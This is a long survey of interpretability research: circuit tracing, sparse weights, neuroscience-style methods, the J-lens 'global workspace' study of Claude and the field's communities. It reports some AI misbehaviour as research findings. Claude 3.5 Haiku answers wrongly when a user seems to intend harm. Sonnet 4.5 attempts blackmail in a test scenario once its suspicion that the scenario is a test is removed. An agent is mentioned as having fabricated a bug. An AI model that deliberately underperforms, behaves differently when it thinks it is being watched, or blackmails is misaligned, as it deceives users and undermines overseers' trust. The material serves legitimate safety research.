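For "Aunt Sally", the important heads combined two preferences, one for names in general and one for names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers removed the "name of aunt or uncle" feature from "Sally" only in these heads' attention calculations, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. They had to change 3% to 10% of all heads, probably because later heads compensated. The mechanism is therefore less tidy than the two-head circuit in small models, though it works in the same general way.

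The new method also has a drawback. Because it uses SAEs instead of transcoders at every layer, the influences that pass through the MLPs are no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt under study. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* describes another method, which uses one forward pass to identify the signals that direct a head's attention, without a replacement model or patching.

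### A causal study: harm pressure

In November 2025, Purvi Goel and colleagues at Anthropic used this kind of analysis to explain why Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes gives a wrong answer to someone who seems dangerous. They wrote 129 two-choice questions, and the model answered all of them correctly. When they added a statement that the user intended to do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%. The base model, from before Haiku's training as an assistant, still scored 100% with those statements added.

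The harmful statement usually did not change which answer the model represented as correct. Earlier work had identified a "correct answer" feature, which is active on the right option in multiple-choice questions. Under harm pressure, this feature's activity fell overall, but it was still higher on the right option than on the wrong one in about 93% of cases.

The attention patterns also suggest that no late step reversed the choice after the model had selected the right option. If one had, the attention heads that normally carry the chosen answer forward should still have favoured the right option. Instead, they gave correct and incorrect options similar attention, often with slightly more on the incorrect one.

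The researchers then looked for something that interfered with these heads and found a feature that is active when the model detects harm and offers a safer alternative. They named it "refuse and redirect". In the query, this feature interacted with "harm detection" features in the keys, but its interaction with the "correct answer" feature was negligible. At a standard answer-selecting head, the interaction with "harm detection" was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random pairs of features. This lowers attention to text that the model represents as harmful, which can include the correct option.

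Steering against the "refuse and redirect" feature alone raised accuracy from 48.1% to 93%. Changing the feature only in the queries of some middle-layer attention heads had the same effect. This second result is stronger evidence for the proposed mechanism, because suppressing a refusal feature everywhere could restore the answers in many ways.

The score of 48.1% also fits this account, since muddled attention would give a result near the 50% expected from guessing between two options. A model that deliberately chose the wrong answer every time would score close to zero.

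Part of the mechanism remains unclear. Suppressing the harm-detection feature on the correct option didn't consistently restore the right answer, although it should have if that feature diverts attention from the option. Increasing harm detection on the incorrect option raised accuracy to 81%. The researchers suggest that the model may assess harm through several features across many layers. They also found that the SAE's reconstruction error interacts with "refuse and redirect" in ways they could not explain. They asked readers to treat the work like preliminary results at a lab meeting.

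A probe would have shown that the model still represents the right answer, and steering would have shown that a refusal feature matters. The mechanistic analysis connected these two facts and ruled out a late reversal. It also led the researchers to a related case, in which a similar interaction seems to reduce the model's attention to medical symptoms when users list them and ask for a diagnosis.

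### Errors, split features and long outputs

Reconstruction errors can hide the computation a safety researcher wants to see. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capitalisation, and Claude refused it. They could not trace how the model had recognised the request, because almost all the graph's nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. Transcoders work worst on unusual text, which people who attack models often use.

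The features can also be too narrow. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with "during" and looked for one feature that was active on all of them. They found none, because the dictionary had split "say 'during'" into several features for different contexts. Larger dictionaries split concepts further. A narrow feature may take over part of a broader one, leaving the broader one to represent something like "US cities except New York and Los Angeles". Researchers deal with this by grouping related features by hand, which takes time and adds another judgement to the explanation.

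Researchers can also mislabel features. In a study of addition, they thought a feature represented sums ending in 5, when it actually represented "numbers ending in 6 and 9". They discovered the mistake because they could check every possible sum in the range, but nobody can check a feature related to refusal so completely.

Even a perfect reconstruction might compute the right output differently from the original model. In tests on the original model, the predicted effects of changing a feature were fairly accurate a few layers later but much less accurate many layers later. The graphs also omit inactive features, which can matter. For example, Claude has "can't answer" features that are active by default and that familiar names suppress. Explaining why Claude invents an answer requires knowing why those features were inactive.

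Each graph covers one output token. Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections, and Lindsey and colleagues say that an experienced reader usually needs one to two hours to understand a graph in broad terms. At one hour per token, a 1,000-token answer would take 1,000 hours. Researchers can study only a few decisive tokens instead, but they need another way to identify them.

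A map of the whole model would avoid the need for a new graph each time. Superposition makes such a map difficult to build because it creates connections between unrelated features. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) calls these connections interference weights and regards them as a central obstacle. In May 2026, a post on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread ranked connections partly by how often the features they link are active together. This modestly improved a language model's ability to predict which features would affect an output. But this ranking can miss a feature that suppresses another, since the two are rarely active together.

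Lindsey and colleagues write that if their methods found no problem in a model, this would be only weak evidence that the model was safe, because the methods could easily have missed a dangerous computation.

### Sparse weights and parameter decomposition

SAEs and transcoders add a second network whose errors then become part of the explanation. Two newer approaches avoid this.

One approach is to train a model that is easier to interpret. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI forced most of a model's weights to be zero during training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron therefore had few connections, which made it harder for the model to spread a concept over many neurons.

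They trained these models on Python code and then removed every part that a given task did not need. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary models that predicted text equally well. In one task, the model had to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron detected any quotation mark, and another distinguished single from double. An attention head used the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and the second's to copy its type to the end of the string.

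Barez and colleagues class weight-sparse training as interpretability by design. The resulting models need 100 to 1,000 times more computing power than ordinary ones of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A readable small model also doesn't explain the large models already in use, though Gao and colleagues report early experiments that link a sparse model to an existing dense one.

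The other approach works on existing models but divides up their weights instead of their activations. Dan Braun, Lee Sharkey and colleagues introduced it in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025). They write the full set of weights as a sum:

W = P(1) + P(2) + … + P(n)

The method trains a set of components that add up to the original weights. Each component should be as simple as possible, and the model should need as few of them as possible for any one input. Because the components are pieces of the weights, they describe the computation itself, whereas an SAE describes only its intermediate results. In the first tests, the method recovered known mechanisms in toy models. A successor, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), made the method less sensitive to its settings and applied it to slightly larger models.

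In the four-case network, one component could hold the weights from the inputs to h1 and another the weights from the inputs to h2. The network needs neither component at (0,0), only the first when one input is on, and both at (1,1), which matches the reading of h2 as a both-on detector. However, both units use the same sum, a + b, so a single component could hold all four weights and be just as simple mathematically. The network would then need one component at (1,1) instead of two, and the decomposition would no longer separate the counter from the detector.

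## Neuroscience-inspired approaches: studying a model as one studies a brain

Dividing up the weights of the four-case network did not settle whether it has one working part or two. Neurologists asked the same kind of question about the brain long before anyone could trace the connections between neurons, and tried to answer it by comparing patients with different injuries. For well over a century, neuroscientists have studied large networks that nobody designed, mostly with sparse measurements and crude interventions. Researchers in the neuroscience-inspired school think much of that experience, including the mistakes, applies to artificial networks.

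Neuroscience offers experimental designs that separate one mental ability from another, theories of cognition that suggest what to look for among billions of weights, and warnings about statistical errors. *Circular Analysis in Systems Neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte et al., 2009) examined 134 brain-imaging papers from leading journals and found that 42% contained at least one analysis that used the same data to select what to study and to measure the effect. Noise in the data then influences which areas are selected, which inflates the measured effect. An interpretability researcher makes the same mistake by picking the most responsive of 100,000 units and reporting its response to the same inputs.

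Researchers in this school have three separate aims. Some apply methods from neuroscience, such as lesion experiments, to models. Others take a theory of how the brain works and test whether a model has a similar organisation. A third group compares models' activations with brain recordings, often to learn about the brain. Success at one aim is little evidence of success at the others. For example, a lesion experiment can work on a model that resembles no brain, and a model can predict brain recordings even when researchers understand neither the model nor the brain.

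### Tuning curves

In 1959, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel reported that many neurons in a cat's visual cortex respond best to a bar of light at a particular angle. A plot of a neuron's response against the angle is a tuning curve. For an artificial unit, it is

T(s) = average activation over inputs whose property has the value s

To measure a tuning curve, a researcher varies one property, keeps everything else as constant as possible and records the average activation at each value. The curve detectors in InceptionV1 have tuning curves for the angle of a curve. Keller and Eisenmann note that some neurons in language models activate for specific concepts. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, the study of character counting, found internal features that each respond to a range of line lengths. The ranges widen as the lines get longer, much as the tuning of number-sensitive neurons in monkeys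 widens for larger numbers.

A tuning curve can mislead if it plots a unit's activity against the wrong property. In the four-case network, h1 averages 0.5 when a is off and 1.5 when a is on. For h2, the averages are 0 and 0.5. Both units appear to be tuned to a, although no probe can read a from the hidden layer. Plotting activity against the number of active inputs is more useful, but the experimenter has to think of that property first. As the number of active inputs goes from 0 to 1 to 2, h1 takes the values 0, 1 and 2, and h2 takes the values 0, 0 and 1.

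### Localisers and lesions

The brain's language areas lie in slightly different places in different people. Neuroscientists therefore use a functional localiser, a short test that finds the areas in each person. A common version compares brain activity while someone reads sentences with activity while they read lists of made-up words. AlKhamissi and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Language Network*, applied it to 18 language models:

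1. Run the model on sentences and on lists of made-up words.
2. For each unit, measure how reliably its activation differs between the two.
3. Select the small share of units that respond most selectively to sentences.
4. Set those units to zero and test the model on language tasks.
5. Repeat the test with the same number of randomly chosen units.

Removing the selected units caused severe language deficits, while removing random units did not. The selected units also predicted recordings from human language areas better than random ones did. Localisers for reasoning and social understanding were less consistent, finding specialised units in some models but not others.

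The design is sound in that it finds units by correlation and then tests their causal role. But comparing them with random units is a weak control, because the selected units might be important for almost everything the model does. To show that they are specialised for language, the experiment must also show that lesioning them leaves some other ability intact.

A test that works on people may also measure something else in a model. The usual localiser for social understanding relies on stories about false beliefs. Keller and Eisenmann describe one in which someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and wrongly expects chocolate. When Tomer Ullman changed details, such as making the bag transparent so that the person could see the popcorn, GPT-3.5 often failed to adjust its answer. In later work, many of these errors disappeared when the story explained what a transparent bag lets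 a person see. The original failures may therefore have come from poor knowledge of transparent bags rather than an inability to represent beliefs.

By the standard of Vilas and colleagues, finding a language network shows only where the relevant units are. It doesn't explain what the model does with sentences that it doesn't do with made-up words, why that helps the model, or how the selected units do it. The answers constrain one another, so proposing a procedure gives researchers a prediction to test about the units. If the procedure compares a verb with its subject, for example, some unit must still carry the subject's number when the model reaches the verb.

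### A double dissociation in the four-case network

A single lesion can mislead because almost any damage may impair performance on a hard task. Neuropsychologists therefore look for a double dissociation, in which one injury impairs task A but spares task B, and another does the reverse. They have traditionally treated this pattern as strong evidence for two separate systems.

The four-case network shows a perfect double dissociation:

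| Input | Intact network | Without h1 | Without h2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0, no | 0, no | 0, no |
| (1,0) | 1, yes | **0, no** | 1, yes |
| (0,1) | 1, yes | **0, no** | 1, yes |
| (1,1) | 0, no | −2, no | **2, yes** |

Removing h1 causes errors only when one input is active, and removing h2 causes errors only when both are. However, h1 is active in all three of those cases, and most active at (1,1). Removing it there changes the output from 0 to −2, twice the change in the cases that fail, but the answer stays correct because both values are below the threshold. The errors alone therefore don't show that h1 handles single inputs and h2 handles pairs.

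Measuring the output instead of the answer would have exposed the error, but the lesions alone would still not show that h1 counts the inputs and h2 corrects the count. Researchers have the same choice with large models, where they can count wrong answers or measure how far the scores move.

### Scoring models against brain recordings

In the third kind of work, people read or listen to text in a brain scanner, and researchers run a language model on the same text. For each small region of the brain, they fit a linear formula, called an encoding model, to most of the sentences:

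ŷ = w·h + b

Here h is the model's activation vector for a sentence and ŷ is the predicted brain response. The brain score is the correlation between predicted and actual responses on the remaining sentences, usually divided by the highest correlation possible given the noise in the recordings. Unlike similarity measures such as RSA, an encoding model can weight each unit differently.

In *The Neural Architecture of Language* (2021), Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 language models with recordings of human brain activity. On one dataset, the best model predicted nearly all the variation in brain responses that was not noise. Models that were better at predicting the next word also tended to predict brain responses better, which the researchers took as evidence that prediction shapes the human language system too. Untrained models also did fairly well, which suggested that the architecture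 was partly responsible.

Feghhi and colleagues (2024) disputed this in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* Earlier studies had often assigned sentences to the training and test sets at random. Brain recordings made close together in time are similar, so the training set contained recordings much like those in the test set. With these random splits, a feature that encoded only closeness in time predicted the recordings better than the language models did. When the test sentences came from separate blocks, sentence length and position explained the untrained models' scores. Those two features and vectors for individual words together explained most of the trained models' scores on the dataset that Feghhi and colleagues examined most closely.

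Better evidence comes from using an encoding model to control brain activity. *Driving and Suppressing the Human Language Network Using Large Language Models* (Tuckute et al., 2024) fitted an encoding model to people's responses to 1,000 sentences, then used it to choose new sentences that should produce unusually strong or weak responses. The predictions held in new participants, which a statistical artefact of the original recordings could hardly explain. But many different computations could track how unusual or difficult a sentence is, so the result doesn't show that the brain and the model process sentences in the same way. A brain score also does little to explain the model, since it relates one poorly understood system to another.

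### The global workspace theory

The most ambitious attempt to borrow a theory from neuroscience used global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars proposed in 1988 to explain why people can report some of what their brains process, while the rest happens automatically. For example, a person can say which word they are reading but not how they recognised its letters. According to the theory, the brain has many specialised processors that work in parallel and mostly in isolation. A small amount of information at a time enters a shared workspace, which broadcasts it to the other processors. People can then report it, hold it in mind and use it for new tasks.

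Information with these properties is called "access conscious". The term describes what the brain can do with the information. Whether it also implies subjective experience is disputed.

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues looked for a similar division in Claude, although no one had built a workspace into the model. They searched for representations that the model can put into words, which is one property of a workspace, and then tested whether the same representations had four other properties of a workspace. Because the search used only the first property, the results of the other tests could have contradicted the theory.

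### The Jacobian lens

An older method, the logit lens, applies the model's final matrix to the residual stream at a middle layer, as if no layers remained, to get a ranked list of words. This works well in late layers but often produces nonsense in earlier ones, because the layers that follow change how the model encodes information.

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, corrects for that change. A Jacobian is a table of gradients, in which each entry gives the effect of a small change in one number on another. The lens is computed in four steps:

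1. Choose a layer k and 1,000 prompts of ordinary text.
2. Compute the Jacobian from the residual stream at each position t to the final stream at t and every later position t′.
3. Average these tables over all the prompts and positions to get one matrix, J(k).
4. Multiply the activation vector h by J(k) and apply the model's usual final steps.

J(k) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(k, t), for t′ ≥ t

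lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J(k) · h))

W is the final matrix and norm is the model's rescaling step. The words at the top of the list are those the activation tends to make the model say, now or later. Averaging matters because a concept may promote a word in one prompt for reasons specific to that prompt. Each token also has its own direction in the residual stream, a row of W · J(k) called a J-lens vector.

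Averaging the gradient can also hide an influence. Suppose the inputs of the four-case network can take any value between 0 and 1. Raising a raises the output where a + b is below 1 and lowers it by the same amount where a + b is above 1. The gradient averages to zero over the whole range, so a lens at the input would show no effect, although the inputs fully determine the output. At the hidden layer, the gradient is always (1, −2), so the lens would be exact.

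Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as all the activation vectors formed by adding a few J-lens vectors, usually at most 25, with non-negative weights. In the layers they measured, the J-space component of activations never explained more than 10% of their variation.

To test causes, they swap two concepts:

h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c), where c = V⁺h

V contains the J-lens vectors for the two concepts, V⁺ is its pseudoinverse, c holds the amount of each concept in h, and σ exchanges the two amounts. If h contains 3 of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant", the swap changes these to 0.5 of "spider" and 3 of "ant". Everything outside those two directions stays the same.

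### The five properties

In the test of verbal report, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the lens showed "Soccer". When the researchers replaced "Soccer" with "Rugby", the model named rugby. In another test, they told the model that they might have injected a thought, and they added the vector for "lightning" while it read the question. The model reported lightning when asked, but did not use the word elsewhere in its answer.

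The second property is control. The model had to copy "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while concentrating on citrus fruits, and the lens showed "orange" partway through the word "crookedly". When the side task was to work out 3² − 2, "nine" appeared, followed by "seven" in later layers. Like people who try not to think of a white bear, the model had difficulty ignoring a concept when told to. The concept appeared less often than when the model was told to think about it, but more often than when it wasn't mentioned.

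One prompt tested internal reasoning by asking for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. Swapping the model's internal "spider" vector for the "ant" vector changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions, such swaps produced the intended new answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concepts took effect earlier in the model than swapping the answers directly, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. This is evidence against the objection that the "ant" vector simply contains some "6", because both swaps should then work at the same depth.

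The fourth property is that many processes can use the same representation. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes a swap of "France" for "China" that changed the model's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency. In the full test, which covered 16 kinds of question, such swaps worked in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. They worked best for countries and poorly for number words, perhaps because the model's representation of a small number doesn't match the vector for any single token.

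These swaps show that J-lens vectors affect the answers, but other directions might do so equally well. Gurnee and colleagues therefore built concept vectors without the lens and split each one into its J-space component and the remainder. They swapped each part separately:

| What they swapped | Report: new concept in top five | Two-step reasoning: new answer first |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
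| J-space component | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The J-space component accounted for only 6–7% of the concept vectors' variance in the report tests and about 10–15% in the reasoning tests. The remainder had a small effect, most of which disappeared when the researchers prevented the remainder from re-entering the J-space. This is the study's strongest evidence that the J-space is special, because both parts came from a vector for the same concept.

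### Automatic tasks

The fifth property, selectivity, does most to distinguish a workspace from an ordinary store of information. The researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French". When asked, the model then named the language as French and changed its example of a famous author in that language from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The same pattern held across eight passages.

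A second experiment examined how the model tracks the number of characters in a line. When the model only had to continue a text with line breaks, no count appeared in the lens, and replacing counts in the forties with counts in the sixties didn't move the break. When it had to state the count, numbers appeared in the lens, and the same replacement changed one answer from 46 to 65. The model needed the count in both tasks but used the J-space only in the second.

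The researchers also removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at every position across a band of layers, except those for words the model was about to say. Under the heaviest ablation, performance on two-step reasoning fell almost to zero, while sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions were nearly unaffected. Translation and sonnet writing fell well below the level of the smaller Haiku 4.5. Performance on mathematics problems fell less when the model could write out its steps, presumably because the intermediate results were then in the text.

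However, the division between automatic and flexible tasks is not always obvious. Performance dropped sharply on trivia questions with free answers, but not on multiple-choice knowledge questions. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that one could define an automatic task in a model as one that doesn't need the J-space. This would make the theory's prediction true by definition, so the informative cases are tasks that people would call automatic before seeing the results, such as continuing a Spanish passage.

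### Capacity, ignition and broadcast

The theory also predicts how the J-space is structured. With layers numbered from 0 to 100, the J-space carries coherent content from about layer 38 to layer 92. Its capacity is limited. Around 25 J-lens vectors are typically active, but when the model reads a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words are present at any point, and only one or two in a single layer. Related words can fill the space together because they describe one category.

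In the brain, information is thought to enter the workspace by "ignition", a sudden jump in activity once a stimulus is strong enough. To look for this, the researchers mixed the input vectors for two countries in varying proportions. In early layers, the activations changed smoothly with the mixture, but from about layer 38 they settled near the pattern for one country or the other. This measurement didn't depend on the lens, so it is independent evidence for the proposed boundary.

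To test for broadcasting, the researchers measured how strongly each MLP responds to a direction. J-lens vectors produced up to about ten times the response of random directions. The researchers also found attention heads that copy J-space content between positions. Removing the top 1% of these heads reduced the detection of injected thoughts from 54% to 9%, while removing random heads did not reduce it.

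### Unspoken suspicions

Because the lens shows words that the model hasn't said, it may help safety researchers find hidden reasoning. In the blackmail scenario, it showed "fake" and "fictional" before Sonnet 4.5 wrote anything. The released model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. After the researchers removed the vectors for words like these, it attempted blackmail in 13. The share of runs in which it explicitly said the situation was a test fell from 71% to 3%. The model still declined in most runs, often on ethical grounds, so suspicion of a test explains only part of its good behaviour.

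The theory also suggested a way to train models. If a model reasons with the same representations that it uses for speech, changing what it would say on reflection should change how it acts. Gurnee and colleagues trained Haiku 4.5 to write short reflections on ethical principles when interrupted during tasks. They never asked for reflections in the tests. On transcripts in which an agent had fabricated a software bug, the model's average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing J-lens vectors related to ethics and reflection raised it to 0.22, so most of the improvement depended on those vectors.

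### What the commentators accepted

Anthropic invited comments from outside researchers, including Dehaene and Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), they call the finding "a landmark in consciousness research". They wrote in their first draft that ignition had not yet been demonstrated, and Gurnee and colleagues then added the experiment with mixed countries. Dehaene and Naccache still see large differences from the brain. The J-space has no dedicated neurons, and a transformer has no loops that could sustain a thought within one pass, though later layers and newly written tokens can partly play that role.

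They also proposed tests from human research. In one, the model read a passage that implied France by mentioning croissants and the Louvre, and had to name the country or avoid naming it. Removing the "France" vector from the early part of the workspace hardly affected naming, but it made the model fail to avoid the word about five times as often. The early representation therefore seems to help suppress the obvious answer, which a naming task alone would not have revealed.

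Butlin and colleagues, philosophers and researchers who study consciousness in AI, accept that some representations in these models are especially accessible, but they are less sure that these form a single workspace. The lens selects directions that affect many future outputs, so we would expect them to have wide influence even if they worked through separate mechanisms. A shared mechanism that controls which representations enter the workspace would be more convincing evidence, but Gurnee and colleagues say they have not found one.

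The study takes no position on whether Claude feels anything, and one experiment shows why the question is hard to settle with this method. Removing J-space content made the model use flatter, more mechanical language to describe its own experience, but also to describe other people's experiences.

Nanda is persuaded that models have something like a working memory, but does not judge whether it resembles the brain's workspace. He also questions the blackmail result, because removing the vectors may simply have stopped the model from writing words such as "test", and its later reasoning depends on what it has already written. He thinks many theories could have led someone to try the reflection training.

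### Reproductions on open models

Nanda and two students reproduced several results on Qwen 3.6 27B, though some effects were weak. The poetry and arithmetic experiments failed, perhaps because of mistakes or because the model is less capable. On two-step questions, swapping the final answer worked better than swapping the intermediate concept. The sceptic's objection about the "ant" vector therefore still applies to Qwen, at least on the fairly easy questions they used.

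Simple J-lens readings have also worked on smaller models. *J-Space* (2026), an independent explainer, reports a test on Gemma 3 4B, a 34-layer model, using a prompt about the animal that spins webs. The J-lens ranked "spiders" first in layers 22 to 24, while the logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26.

*JLence*, a personal project, tested four Qwen and Gemma models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. It reproduced five of the six findings on its own list, including that "Paris" can be read from the middle of the network when the prompt contains a clue about the Eiffel Tower. It did not reproduce selectivity, because swapping Spanish for French made the models both name French and continue the passage in French. In the 9-billion-parameter Gemma, removing a fixed set of J-space directions reduced multi-step reasoning by 35.6%, hardly more than the 31.8% from removing random ones.

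These negative results may be due to the models' size or to differences in method, since the project rebuilt the technique from a written description and often used small samples of text. If the results are correct, small models contain readable intermediate concepts but lack the division between automatic and flexible processing that justifies the word "workspace".

The lens itself may also work only on large models. *J-Lens*, a failed replication on GPT-2, found that the older logit lens did better at all 11 layers it tested. Increasing the sample from 30 text sequences to 150 made little difference, though the original study used about 1,000.

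### The R-lens and the J++ lens

Gurnee and colleagues could not tell whether the early layers lacked verbal content or the lens failed to read it. The *R-lens* suggests that the original lens was at least part of the problem. It follows the same procedure but changes how gradients pass backward through the model, using rules from the attribution method layer-wise relevance propagation. For instance, it treats the rescaling factor as a constant and divides credit equally when an MLP multiplies two signals. These changes reduce the errors that build up over many layers.

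In a question about the country where sushi originated, the R-lens showed "Japan" at layer 2, while the J-lens first showed it at layer 14. At the word "Verona", the R-lens ranked "Italy" first around layer 5, where the J-lens ranked it below 1,000th. The R-lens improved on the J-lens most in the largest model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and not at all in the smallest models. In nearly all the models, removing the R-lens directions for the intermediate concepts in 30 two-step questions also reduced accuracy more than removing the J-lens directions did.

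So the early layers do contain readable concepts. This weakens the lens-based evidence for where the workspace begins, but not the evidence from mixed countries, which doesn't depend on the lens. A concept could also be readable in an early layer before the rest of the model can use it flexibly.

In October 2026, Anthropic described the J++ lens, from a project led by Kola Ayonrinde. Some positions in a text produce very noisy gradients, and the original lens gives them the same weight as the others. The J++ lens groups similar activations, computes a separate Jacobian for each group and learns how to combine the Jacobians, mostly by discarding the groups that give poor readings. It also adopts the R-lens rules and filters out spurious words. In preliminary tests, it found intermediate concepts more reliably than either earlier lens.

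### Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor?

The best-known objection to the whole approach comes from *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017), which applied neuroscience's methods to a chip that engineers already understand, the MOS 6502 from early home computers and game consoles. Jonas and Kording simulated the chip and treated its 3,510 transistors as neurons and three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as behaviours.

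First, they removed each transistor in turn. Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing any of the rest affected only one or two games. Each of these remaining transistors takes part in some basic operation that only some of the games needed. A neuroscientist might conclude that some were "Donkey Kong transistors", although none has anything to do with Donkey Kong in particular.

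Tuning curves gave equally misleading results. Some transistors responded strongly to the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, although they played no direct role in setting it. Average activity across regions of the chip showed rhythms similar to those in brain recordings. Another analysis picked up real signals, such as the chip's clock. But none of the methods led to an engineer's explanation of the chip, in which registers hold numbers and circuits of logic gates add and compare them.

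Defenders of the school correctly reply that artificial networks, unlike brains, allow complete recording and exact intervention. But Jonas and Kording could also record every transistor and remove any one of them without side effects, and their methods still failed.

A better reply is that access allows more informative experiments. A lesion can show only that something stopped working, but when researchers swap "spider" for "ant", or Texas for California as in the earlier example, they can predict a particular new answer. The equivalent experiment on the chip would be to change the number in a register and predict the new sum. Researchers would first need a reason to suspect that the chip has registers, which a theory can provide. By this standard, the swaps are the best evidence in the workspace study, and removing the whole J-space is much closer to removing transistors.

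## The people, institutions and venues of each school

What interpretability researchers look for in a network depends partly on where they trained, who employs them and who will read the explanation. Each of the four schools has a community where most of its methods began, but the communities and schools don't match exactly. Researchers at Anthropic, for example, have published on steering, circuits and the global workspace.

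### Explainable AI and regulated industries

Most people who work on feature attribution call their field explainable AI. LIME and SHAP came from the University of Washington, integrated gradients from Google, and layer-wise relevance propagation from a group based largely in Berlin. Researchers in the field publish mainly at general machine-learning conferences, though since 2023 they have also had the World Conference on Explainable Artificial Intelligence. DARPA, the US military's research agency, was an important early funder and began a four-year Explainable AI programme in 2017.

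These researchers often write for people outside the laboratory, such as loan officers, doctors and auditors. In the United States, a lender that rejects an applicant must give specific reasons on request if it hasn't already given them, but it doesn't have to advise the applicant on what to change. A short list of the inputs that lowered the score suits this duty much better than a circuit diagram.

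Mechanistic researchers usually aim for scientific understanding that is useful to researchers and developers, rather than explanations for end users or the public, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025). The paper also mentions growing demand from regulators.

### The language researchers around BlackboxNLP

Representation analysis owes many of its methods to researchers in natural language processing (NLP). In their history of this community, Saphra and Wiegreffe date its first focused studies of linguistic structure in neural networks to about 2016. Many of these researchers struggled to find an audience until 2018, when the first BlackboxNLP workshop took place. It quickly became one of the most popular workshops at Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) conferences, and in 2020 the ACL gave interpretability its own track at its main conference.

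The community is still largely academic. All eight organisers of BlackboxNLP (2026) are at universities, including the Technion in Israel, Boston University and Tilburg University. Many in the community use linguistics and formal language theory to study what models learn about language. The workshop is also open to other schools. BlackboxNLP (2025) lists mechanistic interpretability first among its topics, which also include probing, attribution and methods from neuroscience. It received 99 submissions and accepted 28 full papers.

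### How "mechanistic" acquired four meanings

Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" at OpenAI. It first appeared publicly in the Circuits thread, a series of articles that he and other OpenAI researchers published between March 2020 and April 2021. At the time, machine learning research focused mostly on computer vision. Saphra found that at ICML 2020, a leading machine-learning conference, more than three times as many papers cited the main computer-vision conference as cited any ACL (computational linguistics) conference. Most interpretability work used saliency maps, the heatmaps that Adebayo and colleagues had tested with random weights. Olah has confirmed that he chose the term to distinguish circuit work from saliency maps.

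The Circuits work was a change of method in computer vision. But in 2021 the Circuits researchers, by then at Anthropic, turned to language models, whose neurons, attention heads and layers NLP researchers had been studying for years. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe the resulting split between the two groups as a historical accident, because the newcomers didn't engage with the NLP researchers who already had similar aims.

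The newcomers and the NLP researchers had little contact. Many of the newcomers came from outside NLP, and some from outside machine learning altogether. They were often drawn by the argument that language models could threaten humanity's survival and that understanding the models could reduce the danger. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their work on forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, in chat groups or at invitation-only workshops. Some opposed academic publication because they feared it would speed up the development of dangerous AI. Saphra and Wiegreffe suggest that the newcomers may have mistaken the NLP researchers' absence from the forums for a lack of interest, when many of those researchers didn't know the community existed.

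As the newcomers' work came to resemble NLP research, it became harder to say what made it "mechanistic". In a popular 2022 guide, Neel Nanda wrote that the field "feels distinct" and pointed to its culture and "research taste". He classed activation patching as mechanistic, but not the paper he credited for the technique.

Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four current meanings. The narrow technical meaning covers research that finds causal mechanisms inside a model, and the broad technical meaning covers any study of a model's internals. The narrow cultural meaning is work by the community that grew up around Olah's programme, whatever its method. The broad cultural meaning is any interpretability research, especially on language models. Applied to work from earlier sections, they give different answers:

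| Work | Narrow technical | Broad technical | Narrow cultural | Broad cultural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olsson and colleagues on induction heads | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Elazar and colleagues on deleting a property | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Hewitt and Liang's probes for parts of speech | no | yes | no | yes |
| An Anthropic list of SAE features without causal tests | no | yes | yes | yes |
| LIME | no | no | no | yes |

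Some researchers want an even stricter technical definition that requires a complete causal path from input to output. Explaining induction heads alone would not meet this definition. Researchers would also have to explain how the model recognises a repeated pattern and how it turns what it copies into a prediction.

The term "mechanistic interpretability" tells readers what kind of evidence to expect only when it is used in its narrow technical sense. Jacob Andreas, an NLP researcher at MIT, wrote in 2024 that the label seemed "mainly a distinction of the authors' social network". Even careful writers use it in more than one sense. Barez and colleagues define it causally, but their survey of mechanistic interpretability also includes probes and methods that trace a model's behaviour back to its training data.

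### Laboratories, forums and investors

AI companies employ many of the best-known mechanistic researchers. Anthropic publishes its researchers' work on its own website, the Transformer Circuits Thread, which carries long papers and short notes on unfinished experiments. Google DeepMind's team also uses forums such as LessWrong, where eight researchers announced the team's turn towards more practical problems in a December 2025 post, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

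Publishing this way is fast and lets researchers share small or negative results. But readers have to judge the work without the reviews and comparisons with earlier research that a conference normally requires.

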